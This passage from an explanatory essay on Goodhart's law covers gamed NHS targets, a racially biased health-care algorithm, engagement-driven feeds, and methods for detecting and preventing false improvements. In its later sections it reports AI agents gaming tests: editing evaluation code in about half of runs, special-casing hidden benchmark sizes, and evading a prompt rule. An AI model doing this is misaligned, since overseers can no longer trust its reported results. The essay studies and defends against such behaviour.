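- **Ambulances:** in 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By the end of 2002–03, the worst trust managed nearly 70%.
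- **Planned admissions:** by March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares of patients waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

The comparison with the rest of the UK makes it less likely that waits were falling everywhere. But all these waiting-list figures came from the health services themselves, and in England some of them were false. Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In some trusts, the recorded times spiked at eight minutes, with very few just above it.

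Trusts also found ways to meet targets without improving care. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could delay the ambulances' response to other emergencies. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits.

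The most serious documented harm was at a large hospital with a target for seeing new eye patients. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count. According to the hospital's incident records, 25 patients lost their vision as a result over two years. Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

Patient surveys help separate real improvement from gaming. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported being within it, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but if they do so in much the same way each year, the rise suggests a real improvement, though the official figures exaggerated how good the service had become.

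Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported gain was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. They also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

The main mechanism was adversarial, since managers had their own reasons to look good and acted to improve the score. The eye clinic also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete proxy, because the measure covered only new patients, who presumably competed with follow-up patients for the same appointments.

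The government published the last star ratings in July 2005, as Bevan and Hood note in a companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). They feared that the replacement, which relied more on self-assessment and less on visits, would make gaming even harder to detect.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A proxy can put some people at a disadvantage even when nobody games it. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients and decide who should be considered. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used example of this software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

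The program was meant to find the patients who needed the most care, but it instead used insurance records to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains why this seemed reasonable. Sicker patients cost more on average, insurers already record costs carefully, and saving money was part of the programme's purpose. Actuaries who reviewed the ten most widely used tools judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

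The researchers compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

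The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and race was not one of its inputs. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Suppose the cut-off is $35,000 and a White patient's predicted cost is $36,000. An equally ill Black patient whose predicted cost is $1,801 lower, at $34,199, misses the cut-off.

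How much correcting the target would change depends on the method:

| Method | Share of Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Original program | 17.7% |
| Swap healthier White patients for sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off are equally ill | 46.5% |
| New program that predicts total cost | 14.1% |
| New program that predicts chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The often-quoted rise from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation. The swaps use the conditions patients had in the year being predicted, information a real program would not have in advance. The last two rows are a better guide to what changing the target would achieve in practice, because Obermeyer and colleagues trained both programs the same way and tested them on patients not in the training data. Choosing a different target nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

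Doctors made the final decisions and had more information than the algorithm, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses from the same groups would have given 26.9%.

The study measured who missed out on extra help but did not follow those patients to see whether they became sicker. The harm is therefore inferred, though the inference is reasonable if the programmes work as well as most health systems believe. A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, notes that the evidence comes from one program at one medical centre. Many similar tools also predicted costs, so the same problem probably existed elsewhere, but its size may have differed.

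The mechanism is closest to the regressional one, because choosing patients with high predicted costs also selects people whose spending is high for their level of illness. That error is random in the standard version, but here it consistently favoured White patients, so averaging over more patients would not remove it.

In October 2019, New York officials told UnitedHealth either to show that its program, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) banned discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Health organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes the department's enforcement plans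 as unclear. A federal court later struck out provisions on gender identity from the rule, and HHS (2026) announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

Researchers have also worked on better targets. The review reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the program. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a method called AEquity needed only 1,024 patient records to identify which target was least biased. These findings don't show how many health systems now rank patients by illness instead of cost.

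### Engagement on social media

Social media companies face a similar choice of target. A feed should presumably show people posts they value, but companies can't ask users about every post, so they predict *engagement*, meaning actions such as liking, replying or watching. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. Engagement is plentiful and easy to record, and people often engage with things they like. Economists also tend to trust what people do more than what they say they want.

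In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well this proxy matched users' own judgements. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

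Everyone rated tweets from both feeds, in random order, so this was not a randomised trial of the feeds. The comparison still accounts for people's choice of accounts, because the newest tweets all came from accounts they followed. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
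| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest ones. The algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

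Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore reinforce their existing views. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

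Ranking by what people say they want also has practical drawbacks. People rarely answer surveys, so companies have far less data on stated preferences than on engagement, and a feed that people prefer might earn less from advertising if they spend less time on it. The simulation also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement. A larger selection might have included more polite tweets from the other side.

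A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how the gap between engagement and preference might arise. It compared the personal values of 715 Americans with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). On average, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values in posts the algorithm promoted. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values much better than the posts they replied to. People often reply to disagree, yet X's algorithm may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, arguing with a post would bring more posts like it. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test.

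None of these studies shows lasting harm. The best evidence for it comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that did randomise people. It assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on hostility between parties or on well-being.

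Whether a change in political opinion counts as harm depends on one's politics, but few people would have chosen to let a program designed to increase engagement change their opinions. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Any harm to society as a whole would be harder to detect, because writers may produce angrier posts once they learn what the algorithm promotes, and users would then see those posts whichever feed they used.

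### How the cases compare

| Case | What improved | Did the goal get worse? | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | Fewer early beats | Yes, deaths more than doubled | Causal |
| English targets | Shorter reported waits | For some patients, though probably not overall | Adversarial |
| Health-care algorithm | Accurate cost predictions | Unknown, but sicker patients missed out on extra help | Regressional, with a consistent bias |
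| Twitter's feed | More engagement | For political tweets, by users' own ratings | Regressional, possibly causal as well |

In both the health-care algorithm and Twitter's feed, the proxy works fairly well on average but means different things for different groups, which an overall correlation would not reveal. Black patients tend to be sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost, and Twitter users are probably less satisfied with a political tweet than with a tweet on another subject that they engage with just as much.

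In both cases, "worse" also depends on the alternative. The health-care algorithm selected fewer of the sickest patients than a program with a better target would have, but it may have done better than choosing patients at random. In the drug trial, the alternative was a placebo, so the treated patients would have been better off if doctors had not treated the proxy.

None of the four cases clearly shows overoptimisation. To show it, we would need to measure the goal at several levels of pressure on the proxy. The ambulance target comes closest, because it had existed since 1996 but pressure to meet it rose in 2002–03, when it became a key part of the star ratings. Reported response times then improved sharply, but Bevan and Hood believe the ratings also led more organisations to game their figures. Without reliable data on how patients fared, we can't tell whether the extra pressure had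 begun to do more harm than good.

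## How can a false improvement be detected?

The heart-drug trial uncovered a false improvement because its investigators counted deaths as well as early heartbeats. For an algorithm, the usual equivalent is a held-out test. Such a test becomes less reliable the more it is used, and it is worthless if a program can interfere with the scoring.

### Why a test wears out

Once people use the result of a held-out test to decide what to try next, later candidates are no longer independent of the test's cases. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead people, using data with no pattern. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label of +1 or −1, and put half in a training set and half in a held-out set. No rule can predict such labels correctly more than 50% of the time.

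A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out sets, then combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule appeared to be right 63% of the time on the held-out set. The analyst had used that set only to check variables one at a time, but each check favoured variables that matched its labels by chance. An average chance correlation of about 0.015 is enough to produce this result. Over 500 variables, it shifts the total 7.5 units towards the right answer, while the total varies randomly by about √500, or 22. The shift is therefore about a third of a standard deviation, which puts a bell curve on the right side 63% of the time.

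Letting earlier scores guide the choice of later candidates makes a test less reliable than testing many candidates does. If all m candidates are fixed before any scores are seen, the number of test cases needed to score them all accurately grows only with log m. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by the same researchers, explains that the number can grow in proportion to m if each candidate depends on earlier scores. Hardt (2015), a co-author, gives the example of machine-learning competitions in a blog post. Teams submit programs repeatedly and see their scores on a hidden set, so scores on the public ranking can keep improving while real performance does not. A company that keeps testing changes on the same internal benchmark has the same problem.

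The researchers' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each test reveals. It compares a candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a small margin, which is varied with random noise, it returns only the training average. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added. In the experiment with random labels, a margin of 0.04 kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. The number of overfitted results that Thresholdout can catch grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out cases, so it suits large data sets much better than a benchmark with a handful of cases.

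### How many cases are enough?

Gallego, whose kernel experiment found that 30% of apparent speed-ups failed on a hidden case, also gives a formula for how far feedback can inflate a score:

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

- **N** is the number of test cases, drawn independently at random from all the cases that matter.
- **B** is the range of possible scores on one case, for instance 100 if scores run from 0 to 100.
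- **k** is the total feedback the search receives, in bits. One yes-or-no answer is one bit.
- **β** is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, so 95% confidence means β = 0.05.
- **r** is the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than r.

The proof bounds the number of candidates the search could reach, using an argument from the Dwork group's *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that k bits of feedback allow at most 2ᵏ different histories. Counting the starting program, the search can reach at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. If a candidate is fixed in advance, the chance that its measured score is more than r too high is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying this bound by 2ᵏ⁺¹, setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

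Suppose a search runs for ten rounds, and each round reveals only whether the new candidate beat the current best. Then k = 10, and at 95% confidence the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 2.996, or 10.62. With three test cases, r is B × √(10.62/6), or 1.33B. A score cannot be wrong by more than its range, B, so this bound rules out no possible error. To reduce r to a tenth of the range, N must be 10.62/(2 × 0.1²), or about 530 test cases.

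| Feedback | Bits | Margin with 3 cases | Cases needed for a margin of 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one final test | 0 | 0.78B | About 180 |
| Better or worse, ten rounds | 10 | 1.33B | About 530 |
| Three speeds as 64-bit numbers, ten rounds | 1,920 | 14.9B | About 67,000 |

The last row matches the feedback in Gallego's experiment. Its margin is very pessimistic, because a model that reads three speeds probably acts on only a few of their digits. A wide margin also doesn't mean that an improvement is false, and most of Gallego's speed-ups did carry over to the hidden case. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply to that experiment, since Gallego chose the three measured cases instead of drawing them at random, and fixed cases are, if anything, easier to exploit.

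In Gallego's proof that comparisons alone can inflate a score, a test has 48 cases drawn from 12 equally common types, and a program can recognise the type. The search puts the types into six pairs and uses one comparison per pair to find which type happens to be more common in the test. The final program is fast on that type and slow by the same amount on the other, so its true average doesn't change. After six comparisons, its measured score is on average at least 3 points too high on a scale of 100, and in simulations it was about 14 points too high.

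By the same formula, the single hidden case in each of Gallego's tasks can't show that a kernel is good in general. It can still expose a bad one, because one slow or wrong result disproves the claim that the kernel is good in general.

### Choosing the hidden cases

One of several practical rules Gallego draws from the failures is to keep the hidden cases out of everything the model reads, including the task description. When Gallego repeated the runs after the leaks, a program checked that no hidden values remained.

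A hidden test can miss a false improvement if the model can guess the test case. Cryptographic standards use only a few common settings, and GPT-5.5 wrote special code for one hidden setting without being told about it. Problem sizes are harder to guess because there are so many, as long as the tester avoids obvious ones. Two of GPT-5.5's kernels had special code for grid sizes such as 256 and 1,024. Tests at the hidden sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed the special code because those sizes are not powers of two. If a hidden size is equally likely to be any of 100,000 values, a kernel with special code for 100 of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of covering it.

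Gallego proves that drawing from so many possibilities limits how much a program can gain by naming particular cases. The proof doesn't cover programs that exploit a general pattern, such as data that is always evenly spread. To catch those, the tester has to change the pattern too, for example by concentrating the data in a few places.

A hidden test should check the answers and also measure the quantity that the search is optimising. The nine kernels that Gallego classed as unevenly tuned all gave correct answers on the hidden case, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them, but eight ran slower than the original.

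Testers should also record why each failure happened, because the failure rate counts both exploits and harmless cases that had no room to improve. An easy first step is a text search for code that checks the benchmark's settings. This finds explicit branches but misses a wrong constant, or a routine that slows down only when the compiler copies it many times.

Forbidding exploits in the prompt is weaker than any of these measures. Opus's sumcheck kernel, for example, got round such a rule without breaking it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a set-up for kernel-writing agents that uses prompts only as guidance. It enforces the rules by inspecting the code before it runs and keeping the reference answers where the kernel can't access them.

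### Protecting the evaluator

Hidden test cases don't help much if a program can alter the clock or the scoring code. Agents that train machine-learning models often work in a folder that also contains the evaluation program. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve the score on three model-training tasks, without mentioning tampering. In about half of the runs, the agent changed the evaluation code and compromised the score.

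Atinafu and Cohen then locked the evaluator by having a clean copy outside the folder calculate the score. Edits inside the folder could no longer change the score, and successful tampering fell to zero. The median run took 25–31% longer, because agents that kept making changes triggered more evaluations and trusted checks. In control runs without edits, the full set of protections added only about 2% to the running time.

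Locking the evaluator does not stop an agent from training on the test data. A scripted attack of this kind succeeded every time until the researchers also blocked access to the test files. Agents acting on their own never tried it. The experiment used the small model TinyLlama and a larger open model, Qwen, so the 50% tampering rate it found may not apply to today's leading agents.

Another defence is to review the candidate programs. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had a second agent read each scored program and bar suspected exploits from producing further candidates. Without such a check, one exploit with an inflated score can become the parent of many later programs in an evolutionary search. On the packing problem they studied, more capable models produced exploits at higher rates, so a search that seemed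 safe with one model may need checks when run with a more capable one.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports how a review system called KernelGuard performed in three public competitions to write fast kernels. KernelGuard uses expert-written rules to look for known tricks, and it flags speeds that the hardware could not physically reach. A language model then reviews suspicious submissions. When the model identifies a new exploit with high confidence, the system adds a fixed rule that can catch the same trick with less compute than running the model again.

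The share of submissions that were hacks fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. This is a large fall on real traffic, but there was no parallel competition without the system, and some competitors may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. Both figures also omit exploits that nobody recognised, and they don't show how many honest submissions KernelGuard rejected.

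### Attacking the evaluator first

Developers can look for exploits before they put an evaluator into use. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to find shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks. The models saw only the task descriptions, but they could pass 323 of the tasks (16%) without doing the work.

The researchers then set up a loop of three agents. A *hacker* tries to pass without solving the task, a *fixer* changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and a *solver* attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop discards the change. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, and fixers share their patches across tasks. The researchers tested the resulting evaluators against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that ran the loop.

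| Share accepted by the evaluator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The 98% in the third row required an extra repair. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard way of loading a custom kernel, so nobody noticed when a patch blocked that method. The evaluator the loop produced rejected every exploit, but also every honest solution. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the restrictions, and the evaluator accepted the honest solutions again without letting the exploits back in.

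The 0% also covers only 133 attempts by Gemini at known exploits, based on 15 published strategies. The researchers scored the same submissions against each version of the evaluator, so an attacker who could adapt to the final version might do better. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

On Terminal Bench, the tasks vary much more, and the loop blocked a smaller share of the exploits while rejecting more honest work. Some tasks need a different environment. One requires the agent to overwrite a file so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

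### Searching for hidden weaknesses

A program that doesn't exploit its tests can also fail on inputs that its developers didn't test. The tool AIChilles (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for such inputs. It runs the original human-written program and the evolved one on the same input and looks for cases where the evolved program does worse. One agent works out which inputs are valid. Four others then search separately for crashes or wrong results, long running times, high memory use and poorer answers. The search favours inputs that make the evolved program behave in new ways, to avoid finding the same fault repeatedly.

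The researchers tested 30 programs that three evolutionary systems and two language models had produced for five computing problems. They found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 in correctness and 6 in the quality of the answer. The total is approximate, because the tool counts two failures as one weakness if the same function dominates both runs. Random testing and other standard methods found some of the crashes but none of the cases with poorer answers.

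One crash was in a load balancer for a mixture-of-experts model, the same kind of program that Cheng and colleagues had evolved. The original balancer chose one expert to copy at a time. The evolved version saved time by choosing up to 20 at once from a fixed list. With only 8 experts and 288 places to fill, the program read past the end of the list and crashed. On other inputs the list was long enough but out of date, because each new copy changes which expert is busiest. The load was then less balanced than before.

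Warning the language model about all four kinds of weakness did not prevent them. Zhou and colleagues then put AIChilles inside one of the evolutionary systems and took 100 points off any candidate in which AIChilles found a weakness. The table shows the scores, where higher is better except in the last row.

| Problem | Human program | Evolved | Evolved with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on processors | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
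| Scheduling database transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Balancing experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Arranging data for a language model | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Cost of copying data between clouds | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

The gain in placing models fell from 19% to nothing, and the gain in scheduling fell from 49% to 3.9%. The lost gains may not all have been false, because the penalty applied to any candidate that did worse on even one valid input, however rare. A program therefore had to come close to a Pareto improvement on the original, a standard that many useful algorithms, including contraction hierarchies, would fail. For balancing experts, the search with AIChilles found a better program than the search without it, though one result could be luck.

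AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but this was no longer an independent test because the search had used feedback from AIChilles throughout. AIChilles is probably harder to overfit to than a fixed list of cases, because it looks for new inputs each time.

### What a proof adds

A program can pass its tests and still have faults. A formal proof shows that a program meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what it must do, on every valid input. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project that develops the Lean proof language, describes an AI system that converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean. The system proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original, as long as the data fits within a size limit.

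A theorem can establish that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, which no finite set of tests could do, but it covers only what it states. A program that stored the data without making it any smaller would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover the software that runs the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib with many unusual inputs, which revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime system.

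The larger risk is a specification that doesn't express what people want. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would pass. In *claimcheck*'s method, one language model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the original request. The tool then compares that description with the request.

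A small omission in a specification can let wrong answers through. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well models write specifications. One task required pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. A model's specification checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another model's version was too strict and rejected correct answers.

Ordinary tests can catch errors that a proof misses. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software along with proofs. One encryption routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded because the specification did not cover that part of the published standard. Tests with known answers for the larger versions revealed the error.

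Proof checkers are software, so they can have bugs too. Trail of Bits (2026), a security company, found a bug that let the prover Lean accept a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. People can guard against such bugs by running a proof through one of several independently written checkers. According to the newsletter *Computer Things*, bugs in provers are much rarer than the other causes of failure in verified code.

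A proof of correctness also doesn't show whether a program is fast. Such proofs would have ruled out only two of the 16 kernels that failed Gallego's hidden test. Kohli's quantum programs came with proofs of the resources they need, because anyone can count a program's operations from its text. A kernel's running time also depends on the compiler, the cache and the shape of the data, so someone still has to time it on cases the search has not seen.

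## How can the target be improved or the optimisation limited?

Tests and proofs catch false improvements after a search has produced them. Designers can also try to prevent them by giving the search a better target or by limiting how far it optimises the existing one. Both approaches need some information about the goal, and most methods give up part of the possible gain.

### Adding what the score leaves out

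A designer can improve an incomplete proxy by adding the missing quantities. In the earlier example of a recommender, whose four attributes share a limited budget, optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives a utility of 14.1, out of a possible 20. Adding diversity to the proxy raises utility to 17.3, with the three counted quantities at about 5.8 each, but well-being still falls to zero.

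Adding well-being would close the gap only if the designer could measure it and give it the right weight. The new term would probably be another proxy, such as survey answers, with errors of its own. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and more. Many of these are hard to measure, and the designer would have to weigh them against one another.

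The designer could set limits instead. Suppose the proxy still counts only revenue and engagement, but neither diversity nor well-being may fall below a floor. The service starts at a utility of 16, with diversity and well-being at 7.

| Floor for diversity and well-being | Final revenue and engagement | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 each | 14.1 |
| 1 | 7 each | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 each | 18.8 |
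| 5 | 5 each | 20 |
| 7 | 1 each | 16 |

The right floor gives the best possible result, but a floor of 7 prevents any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints.

### Revising the score as things change

An incomplete proxy can still work if someone keeps changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources the increase uses. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes, raising the proxy also raises utility, as long as the system stays near its current state. The designer then checks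 the sensitivities again and revises the proxy.

The proof depends on several conditions. The system must not waste resources, so it may lower well-being only to increase something the proxy measures. Without this condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off at once. The system must also change things slowly compared with how fast people respond, and must not stop them from revising the proxy.

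These revisions can end before utility reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process reaches the maximum if each proxy counts the most and least sensitive attributes while the system holds all the others fixed. Suppose revenue is 1, engagement and diversity are each 5, and well-being is 7, so utility is 18. Holding engagement and diversity fixed and trading well-being for revenue until both are 5 raises utility to 20.

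People don't have to put everything they want into one formula, but they need to notice which attributes are becoming scarce, including those the proxy leaves out. For example, a company that learned about its users' well-being a year late would revise its proxy too late. Holding attributes fixed is also difficult when nobody has a full list of them.

### Treating the score as evidence

A system could also allow for the possibility that its score is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as an observation about what the designer wants. By Bayes' rule,

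P(goal | stated score) ∝ P(stated score | goal) × P(goal).

The first term on the right depends on how designers choose scores. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers tend to choose scores that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The score is therefore strong evidence about situations like those in training and weak evidence about others.

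*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a self-driving car whose designer had clear weather in mind. Suppose the designer's goal is equally likely to be driving fast always or driving fast except on ice. Both goals lead to the same driving in clear weather, so the stated score fits both equally well. On ice, suppose driving fast is worth 10 under the first goal and −1,000 under the second, while driving slowly is worth 6 under both. Driving fast then has an expected value of −495, so a car that considers both goals slows down, while one that took its score literally would still drive fast.

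If the designer did want speed on ice, this caution loses the car 4 points. A more serious limitation is that the right goal must be among those the system considers. If none of those goals treats ice differently, the car has no reason to slow down. The calculation is also hard, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, which they report helped to reduce side effects and reward hacking. In the divide-and-conquer method, designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method then combines the rewards as separate pieces of evidence. Its developers found that this made the designers' work easier and led to better performance.

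### Stopping early

A simpler precaution is to stop optimising before performance on the goal starts to decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to explain why progress is so often followed by decline. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat sides.

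Training moves through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the goal fastest, the goal improves too. When training reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lead away from the goal.

Suppose a tutoring program has six hours to divide between drill and explanation. The proxy is a test score, which rises 2 points per hour of drill and 1 point per hour of explanation. The goal is understanding, which rises 1 point per hour of explanation and doesn't rise with drill.

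| Drill (hours) | Explanation (hours) | Test score | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

At first the program has spare time to fill, so it adds both drill and explanation, and both measures rise. Once all six hours are in use, it can raise the test score only by replacing explanation with drill.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that it is safe to continue until the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below

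‖R‖ sin θ.

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's list of weights, ignoring any part that no change of policy can affect, and θ is an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal. In the example, ‖R‖ is √5, or 2.24, and the angle is 63 degrees, so the threshold is 2. The gain is 2.24 per unit before the time runs out and 0.71 afterwards. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops the program at four hours of drill and two of explanation, just before understanding begins to fall.

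The rule protects every goal within the angle θ, so it is often too cautious. If the goal had been to maximise drill, which is only 27 degrees from the proxy, stopping at four hours would have lost a third of the possible benefit.

The researchers tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a path across a grid. Without the rule, performance on the goal declined at some point in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every decline, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of problem. It is therefore most useful where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

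The rule also depends on knowing θ. Too large a value stops training earlier than necessary, but too small a value can make the protection fail completely. Designers could estimate θ by having experts judge some of the system's behaviour. If they can measure the goal that way, they could simply stop training when the measured value falls, although using the judgements repeatedly would make them part of the search.

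### Choosing at random from the good options

A *quantiliser* limits how far a system can favour unusual actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans human traders use, and ranks them by score. It then picks one at random from the top share q, with each action's chance proportional to its frequency in the original distribution.

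If q is 1%, each action in the top group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and all the others become impossible. The expected cost of any hidden harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 100:

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected cost.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would cause a crash costing £1 billion. An ordinary choice has an expected cost of £1,000. If the dangerous plan scores in the top 1%, the quantiliser picks it once in 10,000 times, so the expected cost is £100,000. A system that always picks the highest score might choose that plan every time, costing £1 billion each time.

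This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, but it is useful only if ordinary actions are fairly safe. The essay *when to use quantilization* argues that people may leave some failures out of a reward, but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If one ordinary plan in 200 caused a crash, the limit would allow the quantiliser to cause a crash half the time. Quantilising each step of a plan separately also weakens the protection. A harm that takes three unusual steps can then become up to 100³, or a million, times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour.

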